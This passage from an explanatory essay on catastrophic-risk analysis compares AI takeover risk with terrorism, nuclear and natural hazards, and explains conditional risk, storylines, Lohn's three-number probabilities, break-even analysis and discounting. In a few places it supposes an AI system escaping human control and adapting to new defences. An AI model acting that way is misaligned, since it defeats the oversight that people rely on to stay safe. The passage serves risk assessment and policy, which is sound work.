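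Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer a similar criticism from Leonard Dung. They agree that leaving out safeguards makes their result an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that the true risk is much lower. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could have some other reason, but it probably won't change the estimate much.

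The party is a poor comparison because people know from experience why their friends miss parties, and nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI. The result is also an upper bound only if the probabilities for the listed safeguards are right, and 50% may be too generous given Grossi's point about oversight.

Unknown possibilities affect other technologies too, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders. But an accident record includes accidents from causes that nobody predicted. The world's reactors have had about one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years from all causes, so unlisted causes can't have added a much larger risk than that. AI has no catastrophe record that could set a similar limit.

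### What happened with terrorism

Security analysts have long had to compare conditional and unconditional risks. They often calculate the risk of terrorism as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. Threat is usually the hardest to estimate, so analysts often assume that an attack occurs, which sets it to 1. They call the result *conditional risk*.

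In a hypothetical example, an attack on a stadium has a 50% chance of success and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, while an attack on a power station has a 20% chance and would kill 100. The conditional risks are therefore 500 and 20 expected deaths, given an attack. A government can use these figures to decide which site to guard if attackers are about equally likely to choose either one.

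An estimate that a terrorist attack on a stadium would kill 500 people is more useful for choosing between ways to protect the stadium than for choosing between stadium guards and a flood wall that would save 30 lives a year. If terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the stadium in a given year, the expected toll there is 0.5 deaths a year. The wall would therefore save far more lives than the guards could, even though 500 is much larger than 30.

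The US Department of Homeland Security deals with both terrorism and natural disasters, and had hoped to measure their risks on one scale. The National Research Council's 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* concluded that this was impractical and likely to mislead, because the methods of the time could not reliably reduce such different risks to one number.

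Flood and earthquake specialists have long records and well-tested models, but past terrorist attacks are a poorer guide to future ones because terrorists choose their targets and can change their plans when they see new defences. The council still thought qualitative comparisons could be useful. It was more hopeful about comparing precautions, because one precaution can help against several dangers. For example, a hospital that prepares for an influenza pandemic is also better prepared for a biological attack.

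Its reasons apply even more strongly to an AI takeover. Terrorism has a record of thousands of attacks, while an AI takeover has no comparable record. An AI system trying to escape human control might also adapt to new defences, as terrorists do.

### Storylines and the quality of evidence

RAND's alternative to a ranking was to ask how each hazard could arise, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is and what people can do about it. Researchers sometimes call such an account a *storyline*. It helps a government see which steps in a chain of events are well understood and where it could intervene. For instance, storylines for nuclear war and a supereruption might both include failed harvests, so stored food would help with either, regardless of which is more likely.

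But storylines don't show how likely a disaster is, and readers tend to find detailed stories too believable. Jackson and colleagues complain that studies of AI catastrophe usually address uncertainty in words or through several scenarios, without modelling it explicitly.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes using stories to inform estimates. Analysts use the stories to judge the average rate of catastrophes, which are treated as random events, and the size of the loss from each one. Some stories also identify an earlier action that could have prevented the loss, which can help analysts find useful safeguards. The probabilities still depend on the analysts' judgement.

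RAND's chart of evidence quality and geographic reach can also help a government choose a response. A worldwide danger with poor evidence calls for research and flexible plans, while one with good evidence may justify detailed plans now. But the chart can't show whether a poorly understood danger has a probability of 10% or one in a billion.

Lohn's three numbers, for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, would show the quality of the evidence as well as the estimate. A 25% probability of catastrophe could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) is also 25%.

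The same method can clarify a disagreement. Lohn shows that a worried group at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1% could agree about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

Combining the answers into one result is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns the remaining certainty to there being no catastrophe. One standard rule combines these into a figure of 4.2%. Another gives a range from 3% to 32%, because it treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and says that officials should be as sceptical of these numbers as of ordinary probabilities.

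### Comparing one conditional estimate with another

An analyst can also assume that each hazard has already arisen. The analyst could then compare the chance of catastrophe after an AI escapes control with the chance of a large radioactive release after a reactor core melts, or the chance of a pandemic after an engineered virus infects a laboratory worker.

This comparison is useful for emergency planning because it shows how much protection remains after the first safeguards fail. It doesn't show which hazard is greater overall, because it leaves out how likely each one is to arise. The conditions also have to be at similar points in each hazard's chain of events.

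### Break-even analysis

*Break-even analysis* calculates how likely the hazard would have to be for action to be worthwhile. US agencies have used it for counterterrorism rules when they could estimate the damage from an attack but not how likely an attack was.

Suppose catastrophe has a 20% chance if an AI hazard arises, has no other route, and justifies action if its overall probability is above 0.1%. The break-even probability of the hazard is

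0.1% / 20% = 0.5%.

The government therefore only has to decide whether the hazard has more than a 0.5% chance of arising in the period that the 0.1% covers. Experts who put that chance at 2% and 30% disagree widely, but both figures are above 0.5% and so justify acting.

The 20% may be uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the break-even point could range from 2% down to 0.2%. A hazard with a 3% chance of arising would justify action throughout that range, and one with a 0.1% chance would not justify it at any point in the range. For a hazard with a 1% chance, the decision would depend on a better estimate of what happens after it arises.

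The government also has to choose the 0.1%, which depends on what the action costs and how well it works. Suppose a rule costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 trillion of damage. It breaks even when

$100 billion / (0.5 × $200 trillion) = 0.1%.

If the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth its cost only if the catastrophe had a probability of at least 0.5%, and the break-even probability for the hazard would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

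The value people place on the future can matter even more. Economists often *discount* later losses, counting them for less than losses today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much. If the whole catastrophe were a century away and the government had to pay for the rule now, the hazard would need a probability of almost 10%, instead of 0.5%, to justify it. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a rate of zero in its main calculation because its authors value present and future people equally. Two governments that agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether to act because they use different discount rates.
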